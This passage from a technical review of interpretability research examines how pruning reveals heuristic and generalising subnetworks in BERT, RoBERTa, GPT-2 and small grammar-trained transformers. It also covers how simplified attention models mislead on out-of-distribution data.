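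But the rise in effective size on HANS is partly built into the measure. Before the model generalises, it gets almost no subject-object swaps right, so a heavily pruned subnetwork that also fails on them counts as faithful. Once the full model gets 86.7% of them right, a subnetwork needs at least 83.7% to count. The masks were still trained only on MNLI, which does little to preserve heads that matter for swaps. The larger effective size therefore shows how much of the model this pruning method has to keep. Training a mask on HANS might produce a much smaller subnetwork that does as well.

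Merrill and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, requiring every prediction to stay the same, so a network that was wrong on new data could still have a large effective size. With a criterion based on accuracy, a small subnetwork can match a model that does badly on new data by doing equally badly.

The effective size on MNLI stays flat, which is better evidence against competition between a dense solution and a sparse one. The full model does well on MNLI throughout, so a small subnetwork must also do well to match it. If BERT had switched from the dense solution to the sparse one, the effective size should have dropped.

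A drop might still come later. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. It fitted its training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to generalise. They tracked the effective rank of its weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after generalisation began, whether that was early or late in training. Forcing some of the matrices to have low rank from the start did not make the model generalise sooner, and constraining one matrix this way prevented generalisation in 15 of 20 runs. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. If BERT has such a stage, five epochs of fine-tuning may have been too few to reach it.

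Their results also suggest caution about using accuracy to measure how much of a network is needed. In a second network, keeping 65 of 128 directions in a weight matrix preserved 99% of the test accuracy, but keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values required at least 122. Removing parts that the outputs depend on can leave accuracy unchanged when the best answer has a large lead over the next one. Similarly, a BERT subnetwork that scores within 3 points of the full model may lack heads that the full model uses.

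### What the nine heads attend to

Four of the nine heads mostly link a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Given "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", they connect *doctor* with *doctor* and *president* with *president*, even though the words have swapped places. Other heads in the early layers attend to the previous or next word. Heads in later layers are harder to describe, but they often attend to the marker that separates the two sentences.

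Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that the nine heads compute simple features, but the evidence is suggestive at best. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, not what it passes on or whether later layers use it. Linking repeated words is also useful for much more than the overlap heuristic, as the next experiment shows.

### Removing heads from the full model

To see what the nine heads contribute, Bhaskar and colleagues removed them one at a time from the full model and left everything else in place. In the table, 4.0 means head 0 of layer 4:

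| Head removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause under *if* | Clause under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| Average for heads outside the nine | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| 2.3 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 28.8% | 28.9% |
| 2.5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| 3.7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
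| 3.11 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 70.1% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| 4.0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| 8.2 | 83.7% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 31.6% | 27.5% |
| 8.11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| 9.9 | 83.4% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| 10.10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 together | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing head 4.0 alone lowers accuracy by 0.4 points on MNLI and by 41.3 points on subject-object swaps. Like head 4.0, heads 2.5 and 3.7 link repeated words. Removing all three lowers accuracy to 3.6% on swaps but reduces it by only 2.9 points on MNLI.

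The PAWS results point to some of the same heads. Removing head 4.0 from the QQP model lowers accuracy on the non-paraphrases from 14.8% to 3.3%, and removing head 2.5 lowers it to 9.9%. Removing any one of the other six shared heads changes it by no more than 2.3 points.

The joint effect of the three heads is larger than the sum of their separate effects in the two lexical-overlap subcases but not in the two constituent subcases, so Bhaskar and colleagues' description of it as "super-additive" is correct only for lexical overlap. On swaps, for example, the separate losses add up to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1. For clauses under *if*, the separate losses add up to 21.1 points and the joint loss is 12.9.

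The clearest case is MNLI itself, where the changes from removing each of the three heads separately add up to a loss of 0.1 points, but removing all three together loses 2.9. The heads can apparently substitute for one another on ordinary examples. This may be why all three survive pruning even though the full model works well without any one of them. Once a mask has removed most of the other heads, fewer substitutes are left.

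Early heads may also look more important than they are, because a change in layer 2 or 4 affects every later layer, and the average for heads outside the nine includes many from late layers. Comparing heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 with other heads in layers 2 to 4 would be fairer. An average can also hide a few heads with large effects.

### Why removing them does not make BERT robust

Deleting the heads that implement the overlap heuristic makes this BERT generalise worse. A plausible reason is that the heuristic and the correct solution begin with the same step. To see that "The doctor advised the president" doesn't follow from "The president advised the doctor", the model has to match each word with its counterpart and then compare their roles. The heuristic needs only the matching, but removing the heads that do it also removes the input to the comparison.

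This explanation doesn't account for the model answering "entailment" on 96.4% of the swaps after the three heads were removed. If the heads supplied the overlap information that the heuristic uses, removing them should have weakened the heuristic and made the model answer "entailment" less often. Either the heuristic gets its information from elsewhere in the model or it never depended much on these heads. The result shows that the heads are necessary for handling swaps, but it gives no direct evidence that they implement the heuristic, so "heuristic" may be the wrong name for them.

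Head 8.11 fits the name better. It also links repeated words, but removing it lowers MNLI accuracy by 2.3 points and raises accuracy on all four HANS subcases by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Removing head 10.10 has a similar effect on the two constituent subcases. These gains are small, and they come with lower MNLI accuracy.

It is unclear whether the nine heads alone are enough to produce the heuristic, because Bhaskar and colleagues don't report how a subnetwork made of only those heads would perform, and the subnetworks that behave like the heuristic have about 35. They also don't identify which heads a subnetwork loses when it stops generalising. All 24 subnetworks contain the nine, including the ones that score almost zero on HANS, so heads outside the nine must matter too. Removing one of these other heads lowers the score on swaps by only half a point on average, which suggests that their contribution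 is spread over many heads or that they can replace one another.

### Shortcuts that are easier to remove

Deleting heads does work against some shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They edited about 0.3% of the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When they inserted the name associated with the opposite label into test reviews, accuracy dropped by about 30 percentage points.

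To find the heads responsible for the shortcut, they ran the model on a review with the actor's name, replaced one head's output with its output for a neutral name, and measured how far the prediction moved. A few heads in the last layers had most of the effect, and head 11.2 had a much larger effect than the others. Removing the heads that pushed the prediction most strongly towards a label cut the shortcut's effect from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the unedited reviews by less than a point.

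The likely difference is that a model can judge a review without knowing who was in the film, but it needs to know which words match to judge entailment. The heads also differ, since those in GPT-2 push the answer directly towards a label at the end of the model, while the BERT heads with the largest effects come early and feed many later layers. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for removed ones, so deletion may work less well in more complicated cases.

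Another approach is to leave the heads in place and erase information from the model's internal representations. *UNMASK* (2026) includes HANS results for one such method, LEACE, which removes the information about a chosen feature that a linear classifier could read. In BERT, LEACE raised accuracy on lexical-overlap cases where the right answer is non-entailment from 9.5% to 50.2%. But accuracy on the entailment half fell to 72.2%, while every other method kept it above 97%. Training with product of experts, the loss that Liu and colleagues used, reached 54.3% on the same non-entailment cases without that fall. So BERT can learn to rely less on overlap and still recognise valid entailments, but erasing the information afterwards also makes it worse at recognising them.

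Meissner and colleagues trained masks over individual weights with a debiasing loss, which raised HANS accuracy. The mask they examined removed more weights from early layers than from late ones, and more from attention than from feed-forward blocks. They suggest that attention heads in early layers may encode the bias, but they also mention a simpler explanation, that late layers are more specific to the task and so harder to prune without losing accuracy. Despite the apparent conflict, this study and the previous one can both be right, because a mask over weights can remove part of a head and keep the part that matches words.

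### Weaker effects in RoBERTa, mixed ones in GPT-2

The results for RoBERTa-base partly confirm the account. Its twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity share eleven heads, which were again present before the model began to generalise, and its effective size on HANS rises as it generalises. Removing a single head has less effect than in BERT. Removing the most important head, 6.11, lowers accuracy on swaps from 99.4% to 89.8% and on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%. Seven of the eleven heads each lower accuracy on clauses under a verb by 10 points or more when removed, compared with an average of 0.8 for the other heads. No single removal lowers accuracy on MNLI by more than 0.6 points. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't remove several heads at once from RoBERTa, so it isn't known whether its accuracy on HANS would collapse as BERT's did.

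In GPT-2, some of the twelve shared heads raise accuracy and others lower it. On clauses under *if*, removing head 1.0 or 4.9 lowers accuracy from 47.4% to 34.5%, but removing head 5.5 raises it to 57.6%. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-2 has heuristics for both labels.

Part of this is a change in which label GPT-2 prefers. Removing head 1.0 or 4.9 raises accuracy on clauses under *since*, where the right answer is entailment, and removing 5.5 lowers it. But the average of the *if* and *since* scores also changes, from 68% for the full model to 63% without 1.0 or without 4.9, and to 71% without 5.5. The first two heads therefore seem to help GPT-2 tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and 5.5 seems to hinder this slightly. These differences are much smaller than those in BERT.

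### Later work on shared parts

Models that have not been fine-tuned also contain a simple core that pruning preserves and the full model depends on. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) trained masks over the weights of language models with up to a billion parameters to find subnetworks that predict the next word from the current word alone. Models make these simple predictions early in training and better ones later, but the subnetworks were still present at the end of training. In the largest model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights reproduced the simple predictions with a correlation of 0.96.

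Removing these subnetworks badly damaged the full models' predictions. The subnetworks also overlapped considerably with those Chang and Bergen found by pruning for ordinary next-word prediction. As in BERT, the model seems to build on the simple solution it learned first. But here the core is useful for all text and lies mostly in feed-forward layers. It is more a general-purpose component than a shortcut, and the same may be true of BERT's word-matching heads.

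*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies heads in Gemma 3 1B that help the model handle syntax in sentences like "I know what the doctor saw", where *what* is the object of a verb that comes later. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. Accuracy moved in the direction we would expect if syntactic heads counteract the heuristic. But it stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give, and a slight shift towards "non-entailment" could produce the same change.

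No later study seems to have tested the heuristic core directly. The BERT results for MNLI come from one fine-tuned model, which was unusually good on swaps. Repeating the head removals on runs like McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs would show whether the same heads matter in every run. It would also show whether runs that fail on HANS have the same early heads and lack only the later ones, as the heuristic-core account implies.

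## Subnetworks with different rules in transformers trained on ambiguous grammar data

Google pretrained BERT on billions of words, so it is hard to say when its heads learned what they do. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, instead trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew every sentence the models had seen. The sentences fit two different grammar rules, and the researchers pruned attention heads to see which rule the models had learned. They found subnetworks for both rules, including some that generalised far better than the full models.

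### Two rules for forming a question

The main task is to turn an English statement into a question by moving one auxiliary verb (*do*, *does*, *don't* or *doesn't*) to the front. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical rule*, which is correct in English, moves the main verb's auxiliary.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
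| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

Both rules give the right answer for all 50,000 questions in the training data, which are like the first row or simpler. The generalisation set has 10,000 statements like the second row, where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. A model that follows the linear rule scores 100% on ID data and 0% on the generalisation set, while one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both. Accuracy depends only on the first word of the question, so guessing among the four auxiliaries gets 25%. The generalisation score therefore distinguishes a model that follows the shortcut from one that guesses, which the overall score on HANS does not.

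The training data also include 50,000 statements that the model only has to copy. Some have the same structure as the second row, so the model is trained to copy such sentences but never to turn them into questions.

The copied sentences strongly affect which rule a model learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained the same kind of model with 50 random seeds and varied this half of the data. No seed learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no copied sentences in which a clause interrupts the main one, but most seeds did when all the copied sentences were of this kind. They argue that predicting the next word in such a sentence requires connecting the verb to a subject several words back, which is easier with a representation of the sentence's structure. The training data therefore still contain evidence about structure, even though they are ambiguous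 about questions.

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 18 million parameters. The models learned to predict each word from the ones before it over 300,000 training steps. They reached 100% accuracy on in-distribution data early and began to generalise later. Final accuracy on the generalisation set averaged about 75% over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

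That average may not describe any single model well. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the runs that stabilised ended at either 100% or 0% OOD accuracy, and the others kept switching between the two rules while their ID accuracy stayed stable. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses 80 seeds per setting on the same task and also describes two clusters of scores.

### Three masks for the same model

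Ahuja and colleagues froze each model's weights and trained a mask with one entry per head, using the hard concrete method that Bhaskar and colleagues also used. A removed head outputs zeros, not its average output. The loss L is the negative log-probability of the correct first auxiliary, so the masks learn from correct answers and not from the full model's predictions. Let C be a penalty that grows with the number of heads kept, and let λ, here 0.015, control its strength. The three masks differ only in the data that enter the loss:

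| Mask | Training minimises | Generalisation accuracy after 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 30% |
| Train-prune | L(training data) + λC | 23% |
| Gen-prune | L(generalisation data) + λC | 100% |
| Train\Gen-prune | L(training data) − L(generalisation data) + λC | 0% |

Train-prune is closest to ordinary pruning. It removed about 80% of the heads and preserved ID accuracy, but generalisation accuracy fell by 7 points. Generalisation also fell in most of the BERT experiments. The train-prune result is weak evidence by itself because it comes from one checkpoint, and generalisation accuracy in this kind of model can swing widely during training.

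Gen-prune uses 100 examples from the generalisation set, 1% of the total. The subnetwork it found gets the whole set right, although the full model fails on 70% of it.

Train\Gen-prune rewards a subnetwork for being right on the training data and wrong on those 100 examples. Its subnetwork kept 100% accuracy on ID data, and Ahuja and colleagues describe its behaviour as equivalent to the linear rule. But a score of 0% only means the subnetwork never chose the main verb's auxiliary, and it could have put an auxiliary in front that wasn't in the sentence.

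A second task, changing a past-tense sentence to the present, gives more direct evidence. The verb should agree with its subject ("my zebra by the yaks swims"), not the nearest noun. Subtracting the loss made mask training unstable on this task, so Ahuja and colleagues instead trained the mask on answers that follow the linear rule (agreement with the nearest noun). They again found subnetworks for both rules.

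### Both rules persist through training

To see when the subnetworks appear, they saved the model every 1,000 steps and fitted all three masks to each copy. From about 6,000 steps, Train\Gen-prune could find a subnetwork with 100% accuracy on in-distribution data and 0% on the generalisation set. Gen-prune first found one with 100% accuracy on the generalisation set at about 9,000 steps, when the full model scored about 5% on that set.

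Both subnetworks could still be found for most of the remaining training, apart from some spikes in the linear subnetwork's score during the first third. The linear subnetwork persisted even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. In the network that Merrill and colleagues studied, by contrast, the poorly generalising part decayed.

Pruning can therefore reveal much better generalisation than the full model shows. At 9,000 steps, switching off some heads raised accuracy from 5% to 100% without changing any weights. But finding the right heads took 100 labelled examples of the kind that the full model gets wrong. Someone with just ID data can fit only the Train-prune mask, which made generalisation slightly worse.

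### Does the mask find the rule or teach it?

A mask fitted to generalisation data might create the hierarchical rule instead of finding it. The masks that Liu and colleagues trained on HANS had the same problem.

Masking alone can improve an untrained network's performance. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes a mask that raises an untrained image classifier's accuracy from chance (10%) to nearly 40%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) finds masks that make networks with random weights perform as well as an ordinary dense network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves a similar result for approximating any small transformer. A sufficiently large transformer with random weights and four times as many layers can, with high probability, be pruned to closely match the small one.

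These results are about masks over individual weights. A mask over 48 heads holds at most 48 bits, and storing the right auxiliary for 100 examples could take 200, so the mask can't just memorise them. It also works on thousands of sentences that it was not fitted to. Still, a mask over 48 heads can select any of about 280 trillion subnetworks, and one of them might follow the hierarchical rule by combining heads in a way that the full model never does.

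Ahuja and colleagues therefore fitted the same masks to models with random weights, and all three methods failed. *Break It Down* (2023) uses the same kind of control and explains why it is needed. If mask training worked equally well on a random model, the subnetwork's behaviour would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

However, this control is easy to pass. A random model has learned nothing about English, so it may be unable to recognise an auxiliary whichever heads remain. A harder test would use a model that has learned the same words and sentence structures but whose training gave it no reason to learn the rule.

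### Adding examples that fit only one rule

In another experiment, which comes close to that test, Ahuja and colleagues supplemented the 100,000 training examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. The full model then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and Train\Gen-prune no longer found a linear subnetwork. Across 128 combinations of settings for the mask training, the lowest generalisation accuracy they reached was 25%, the same as guessing, so the masks could damage the hierarchical rule but could not replace it with the linear one.

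In the reverse experiment, they added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule. The full model settled at 0% on the generalisation set, and Gen-prune failed to find a subnetwork that scored 100% on both kinds of data. Later in training, it found subnetworks with higher generalisation accuracy, but their in-distribution accuracy was very low.

Checking ID accuracy is important because the generalisation set has its own shortcut. In sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the correct auxiliary to move is also the last one. A mask fitted only to these sentences could produce a subnetwork that always moves the last auxiliary, which would fail on the sentence about the dogs. Ahuja and colleagues don't count a subnetwork as hierarchical if it does badly on ID data.

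These experiments are better evidence than the results from random models that the masks find something already present. The models had the same architecture, vocabulary and most of the same training data, yet the masks could recover a rule only if training had not ruled it out. The mask could still help create the rule, since a model trained on ambiguous data might contain most of what the hierarchical rule needs, with the mask removing whatever interferes.

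Failing to find a subnetwork also doesn't prove that the rule is absent. Models with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same results as those with 8, but in models with one head per layer, neither Gen-prune nor Train\Gen-prune succeeded on average. Those full models still scored about 70% on the generalisation set, better than the models with 4 heads. They have six heads in total, which allows only 64 possible subnetworks, and if both rules depend on the same heads, no mask over whole heads can separate them. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this result.

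### Heads that predict the rule without being needed for it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) later looked for attention heads that carry the hierarchical rule in the full model. They examined 79 models trained on the same question task, which differed essentially only in their seeds. Using only in-distribution sentences, they identified such heads in 59 models. In each of these, at least one head in the first three layers consistently attends to the main verb's auxiliary just before the question begins.

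Models with such a head were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule. Based on the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report, about 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed it, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. But when they replaced these heads' attention patterns with average or uniform ones, generalisation accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average, and in-distribution accuracy did not change.

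In BERT, removing head 4.0 alone lowered the score on swapped subjects and objects by 41 points. Removing a head is not equivalent to making its attention uniform, since a head with uniform attention still passes on some information. Even so, the result suggests that the question models have other ways to find the right auxiliary. A subnetwork that follows the hierarchical rule may be one of several that can find it.

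Li and colleagues also trained 270 smaller models to judge strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules, one that only counts opening and closing brackets and one that checks whether they nest properly. The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on strings where the two rules disagree, making some models worse and others better depending on the type of head they contained. The change in in-distribution accuracy was only weakly correlated with the change on these strings (0.24).

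On strings where the main rules disagree, some of the one-layer models judged each string by its first bracket alone. This heuristic would get a quarter of the ID examples wrong, but these models got at least 99% right. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on ID data. It appeared only in models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The heuristic resembles the linear subnetwork that Ahuja and colleagues could still find late in training, although Li and colleagues inferred it from the models' answers and did not isolate it by pruning.

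### Coexisting rules and the heuristic core

Ahuja and colleagues regard their results as consistent with those for BERT, since both studies found subnetworks of one model that match on in-distribution data and differ elsewhere. The results do seem to differ from the heuristic-core account of BERT, in which all subnetworks share a set of heads and generalisation comes from adding more heads, because Ahuja and colleagues found two subnetworks that follow different rules.

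The linear and hierarchical subnetworks may overlap, but Ahuja and colleagues don't report how many heads the two have in common. Both rules require the model to recognise auxiliaries and move one to the front, so the subnetworks could share the heads that do this and differ only in how they choose which auxiliary to move. Such a shared core would resemble BERT's, and it would also fit the failure of both masks in the one-head models.

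The two studies also fitted their masks to different data. Bhaskar and colleagues used only ID data, from MNLI or QQP, so the fitting did not favour subnetworks that generalise better than the full model. Of Ahuja and colleagues' three masks, only Train-prune is comparable, and it too lowered generalisation accuracy. The counterpart of Gen-prune would be a mask fitted to HANS examples that covers BERT's heads and feed-forward blocks. Liu and colleagues fitted masks to HANS, but over individual weights.

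The training data may explain some of the remaining difference. In the question task, no training question contradicts the linear rule, whereas about 0.2% of MNLI's training examples clearly contradict the word-overlap heuristic. Ahuja and colleagues removed the linear subnetwork by including examples that contradict the linear rule, but these made up 9% of the data, and they did not try smaller amounts. It is therefore unclear whether MNLI's few counterexamples are enough to prevent a separate heuristic subnetwork from forming in BERT.

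Pre-training is another possible reason. If BERT's word-matching heads existed before fine-tuning, a heuristic and a better solution would both naturally use them. The question models started without such heads and had to learn both rules from the same small set of sentences.

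## Simplified representations in bracket and code models

Ahuja and colleagues removed whole attention heads. Researchers who want to interpret a model often keep the heads and simplify the vectors inside them, which have too many dimensions to inspect directly. They may plot the vectors along the two or three directions in which they vary most, or sort them into groups, and use the result to describe how the model works. This describes a simplified model, so it predicts the original's behaviour only as far as the two behave alike.

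In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of brackets and on computer code. They then simplified the models' internal vectors, without retraining any weights, and compared the simplified models with the full ones. The simplified models consistently matched the full ones better on in-distribution data than on out-of-distribution data. In some cases the simplified model failed to generalise where the full model succeeded, and in others it generalised better than the full model.

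### Three ways to simplify an attention head

An attention head computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector k for every position it can look at. The score of position j is

s_j = q · k_j / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l).

The head then averages information from all the positions, using these weights.

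One simplification uses *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. Researchers run the model on sample inputs, stack the resulting keys and queries as the rows of a matrix X, and factor it as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the singular vectors. They come in order of how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for, which equals their share of the variance if the vectors average to zero. Let V_r hold the top r columns. Projecting onto them changes the score to

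s_j = (V_rᵀq) · (V_rᵀk_j) / √d,

so each key and query now consists of r numbers instead of d. This is the *rank-r* version of the head.

Clustering sorts the sample vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group. The head can then distinguish only as many kinds of key as there are groups.

*One-hot attention* gives the top-scoring position a weight of 1 and every other position 0, so weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0. It needs only the scores for the current input. SVD and clustering need sample data, and if that data is in-distribution, they may discard directions that the model uses only on other data.

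### Brackets as a test of generalisation

In the bracket language, each opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs must nest properly. For example, "( [ ] { } )" is valid, but "( [ ) ]" is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, which reaches 2 in the valid example. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict each bracket from the ones before it, using training data with 20 bracket types and a depth of up to 10.

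The next opening bracket can be of any type, but a closing bracket has only one correct type. After "( [ ] {", it is "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. To find that bracket, the model must ignore pairs that have already closed. Two layers are enough. The first can compute the depth at each position, and the second can attend to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) note in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, drawing on this study and earlier work, that transformers trained on such strings tend to represent depth strongly in their early layers.

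The *structure* of a string is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "( [ ] )" and "{ ( ) }" have the same structure. One test set contains only structures from the training data, another contains only new structures, and a third contains strings nested more than 10 levels deep.

The set of seen structures also has shorter strings than the set of new ones. This is hard to avoid, because a long structure from the training data is very unlikely to come up again by chance. There are 16,796 possible structures with 20 brackets and billions with 40. If a simplified model does worse on new structures, their extra length may be part of the reason.

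### Two measures of agreement

Friedman and colleagues mainly measured how closely a simplified model matches the full one. For attention, they calculated the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two models' attention weights, which is the quantity D in Xu and colleagues' probability loyalty. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when the weights are identical and 1 when the models attend to entirely different positions. For outputs, they measured the share of predictions on which the two models agree.

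The two measures can disagree. If a head divides its attention 60/40 between two positions, one-hot attention changes this to 100/0 and D is 0.24, but the prediction may well stay the same. A much smaller change in attention can alter the prediction if the model's top two predictions were nearly tied. Neither measure depends on which answer is correct.

### New structures and greater depth

Projecting keys and queries onto four dimensions left nearly 100% of the predictions unchanged on seen structures, but four dimensions were not enough on unseen structures. Someone who tested the projection only on seen structures could have concluded that four dimensions contained everything the head used.

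The differences at greater depth also affect accuracy. A rank-8 version of the model fails at depths 11 and 12, where the full model often succeeds. This is probably because the sample data never go deeper than 10, so the directions that separate depth 11 from depth 12 may not be among the top eight. Someone who studied only the rank-8 version would underestimate how well the full model works just beyond its training depth.

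In the bracket model, some of what the projection removes is needed for generalisation. Merrill and colleagues found the opposite in their grokking network, where a few neurons contained the solution that generalised and the rest interfered with it.

One-hot attention has the opposite effect to the projection, making the model slightly more accurate than the full model at greater depth. It is still unfaithful, since a researcher relying on it would overestimate the full model's accuracy. Sample data can't explain this mismatch, because one-hot attention doesn't use any.

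### Why sharper attention can help

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason for the improvement in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They prove that softmax attention must spread out as inputs get longer. If all of a head's scores lie within a range of δ, no position among n can receive a weight above e^δ/n. Every position, however low its score, adds to the softmax denominator and so slightly reduces the top position's weight.

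In Google's language model Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.7 across heads on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If one position has the top score and all the others score 5.7 lower, the top position gets 75% of the attention when there are 100 positions, but only 23% when there are 1,000.

Deeply nested strings tend to be long, so the bracket model's attention to the matching bracket may weaken in the same way. One-hot attention restores it to full strength if the matching bracket still has the highest score, but discards that bracket if another scores higher. Veličković and colleagues warn that switching a trained transformer to one-hot attention can lower its accuracy for this reason. They did not study the bracket model, so this remains one possible explanation.

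Li and colleagues made the opposite change by flattening attention in their bracket classifiers, with different effects for two kinds of head. Some heads always attend to violations, the positions by which more brackets have closed than opened. Flattening made models with these heads worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Other heads attend to violations if the string ends on one and to the remaining positions otherwise, and models with these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings.

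A quarter of the heads in the latter group also changed their pattern on OOD strings, consistently attending to violations even though the strings did not end on one. A description of a head based on ID data can therefore be wrong on other data, even if nobody has simplified the head.

### Java and other programming languages

In a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues trained models to complete Java code and tested them on other programming languages and on Java code with deeper nesting. They found no generalisation gap for deeper Java, so greater depth is not always a problem for simplified models. In the bracket strings, the type of a closing bracket depends entirely on one earlier bracket. Real code has many other clues, such as nearby words and punctuation, which may be enough for a simplified model to make the same predictions.

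Other programming languages did produce a gap, which was largest when the model had to predict words that had already appeared in the code. For example, if a program defines a variable called `customerBalance` and a later line begins with `customerB`, a copying head can find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. When the researchers simplified one such head, agreement with the full model on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.

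The simplified model made a different prediction for a quarter of the repeated words even in Java, and for up to 39% of them elsewhere. An average over all predictions would partly hide this, because most kinds of prediction depend less on copying. Copying probably suffers most because the head must pick out one earlier word from many similar ones, so a small error in its keys and queries can make it attend to the wrong one.

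### Sample data that miss part of the model's behaviour

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes for the gaps. The data used to fit a simplification may not represent the data it is later applied to, and SVD may discard features that matter for generalisation but account for little of the variance.

Projecting keys and queries also saves memory, because a language model stores the keys of all the words it has already processed, and shorter keys take up less space. Work on compression therefore gives some evidence about the sample data. *Eigen Attention* (2024) describes a method that finds a shared set of directions for keys and queries from samples of Wikipedia text. This is essentially the SVD simplification, used to reduce the memory a model needs to run.

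The main directions may depend on the sample used to find them. *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024) analysed the keys of 11 language models on encyclopedia articles, web pages and books. In heads with 128 dimensions, about 80 were enough for 90% of the variance, and the number required in each layer was much the same for all three kinds of text. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three are ordinary English prose, and two datasets can require the same number of dimensions even if the dimensions themselves differ.

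In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted the directions of a projection to Wikipedia text and measured how much of the vectors the projection missed. The error was 0.035 on similar text but 0.255 on news articles, about seven times as much. After they updated the projection on a short stretch of the news text, the error fell to 0.097.

They also tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The model solved 43.3% of them without compression, none with any of three methods that use fixed projections, and 13.0% with the updating method. Unrepresentative data can't explain all of these differences. The model writes long solutions, so small errors can build up. The updating method also leaves the keys that it approximates worst uncompressed. On a set of retrieval tasks, leaving those keys uncompressed raised average accuracy from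 38.9% to 57%, and updating the directions raised it only to 60%.

### Features with little variance

Low-variance features can cause trouble even when the sample is perfectly representative. Suppose keys and queries have only two dimensions. The first number in each vector is 3 or −3, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The first number accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance, so a rank-1 projection keeps only that one. For the query (3, 1), leaving out the division by √d, the scores are:

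| Key | Full score | Rank-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the correct position | 10 | 9 |
| (−3, 1), an easy competitor | −8 | −9 |
| (3, −1), a hard competitor | 8 | 9 |

With the easy competitor, the full head and the rank-1 head both put nearly all their attention on the correct position. With the hard competitor, the full head puts 88% of its attention there and the rank-1 head puts 50%. If the in-distribution test data contain almost no hard competitors, one dimension will seem to be enough. Fitting the projection to more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the second dimension would still account for only 10% of the variance.

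Trained networks can have features like this. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report an easy feature, the value of one particular input, and a hard one, whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd or even. It learned both perfectly. But a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

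They then kept only the main directions in that layer. With two directions, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, and it needed at least four to improve. To check that the network used the weaker signal for the hard feature, they pushed the layer's activity along that feature's direction. This reversed the network's outputs for the hard feature and left those for the easy one unchanged.

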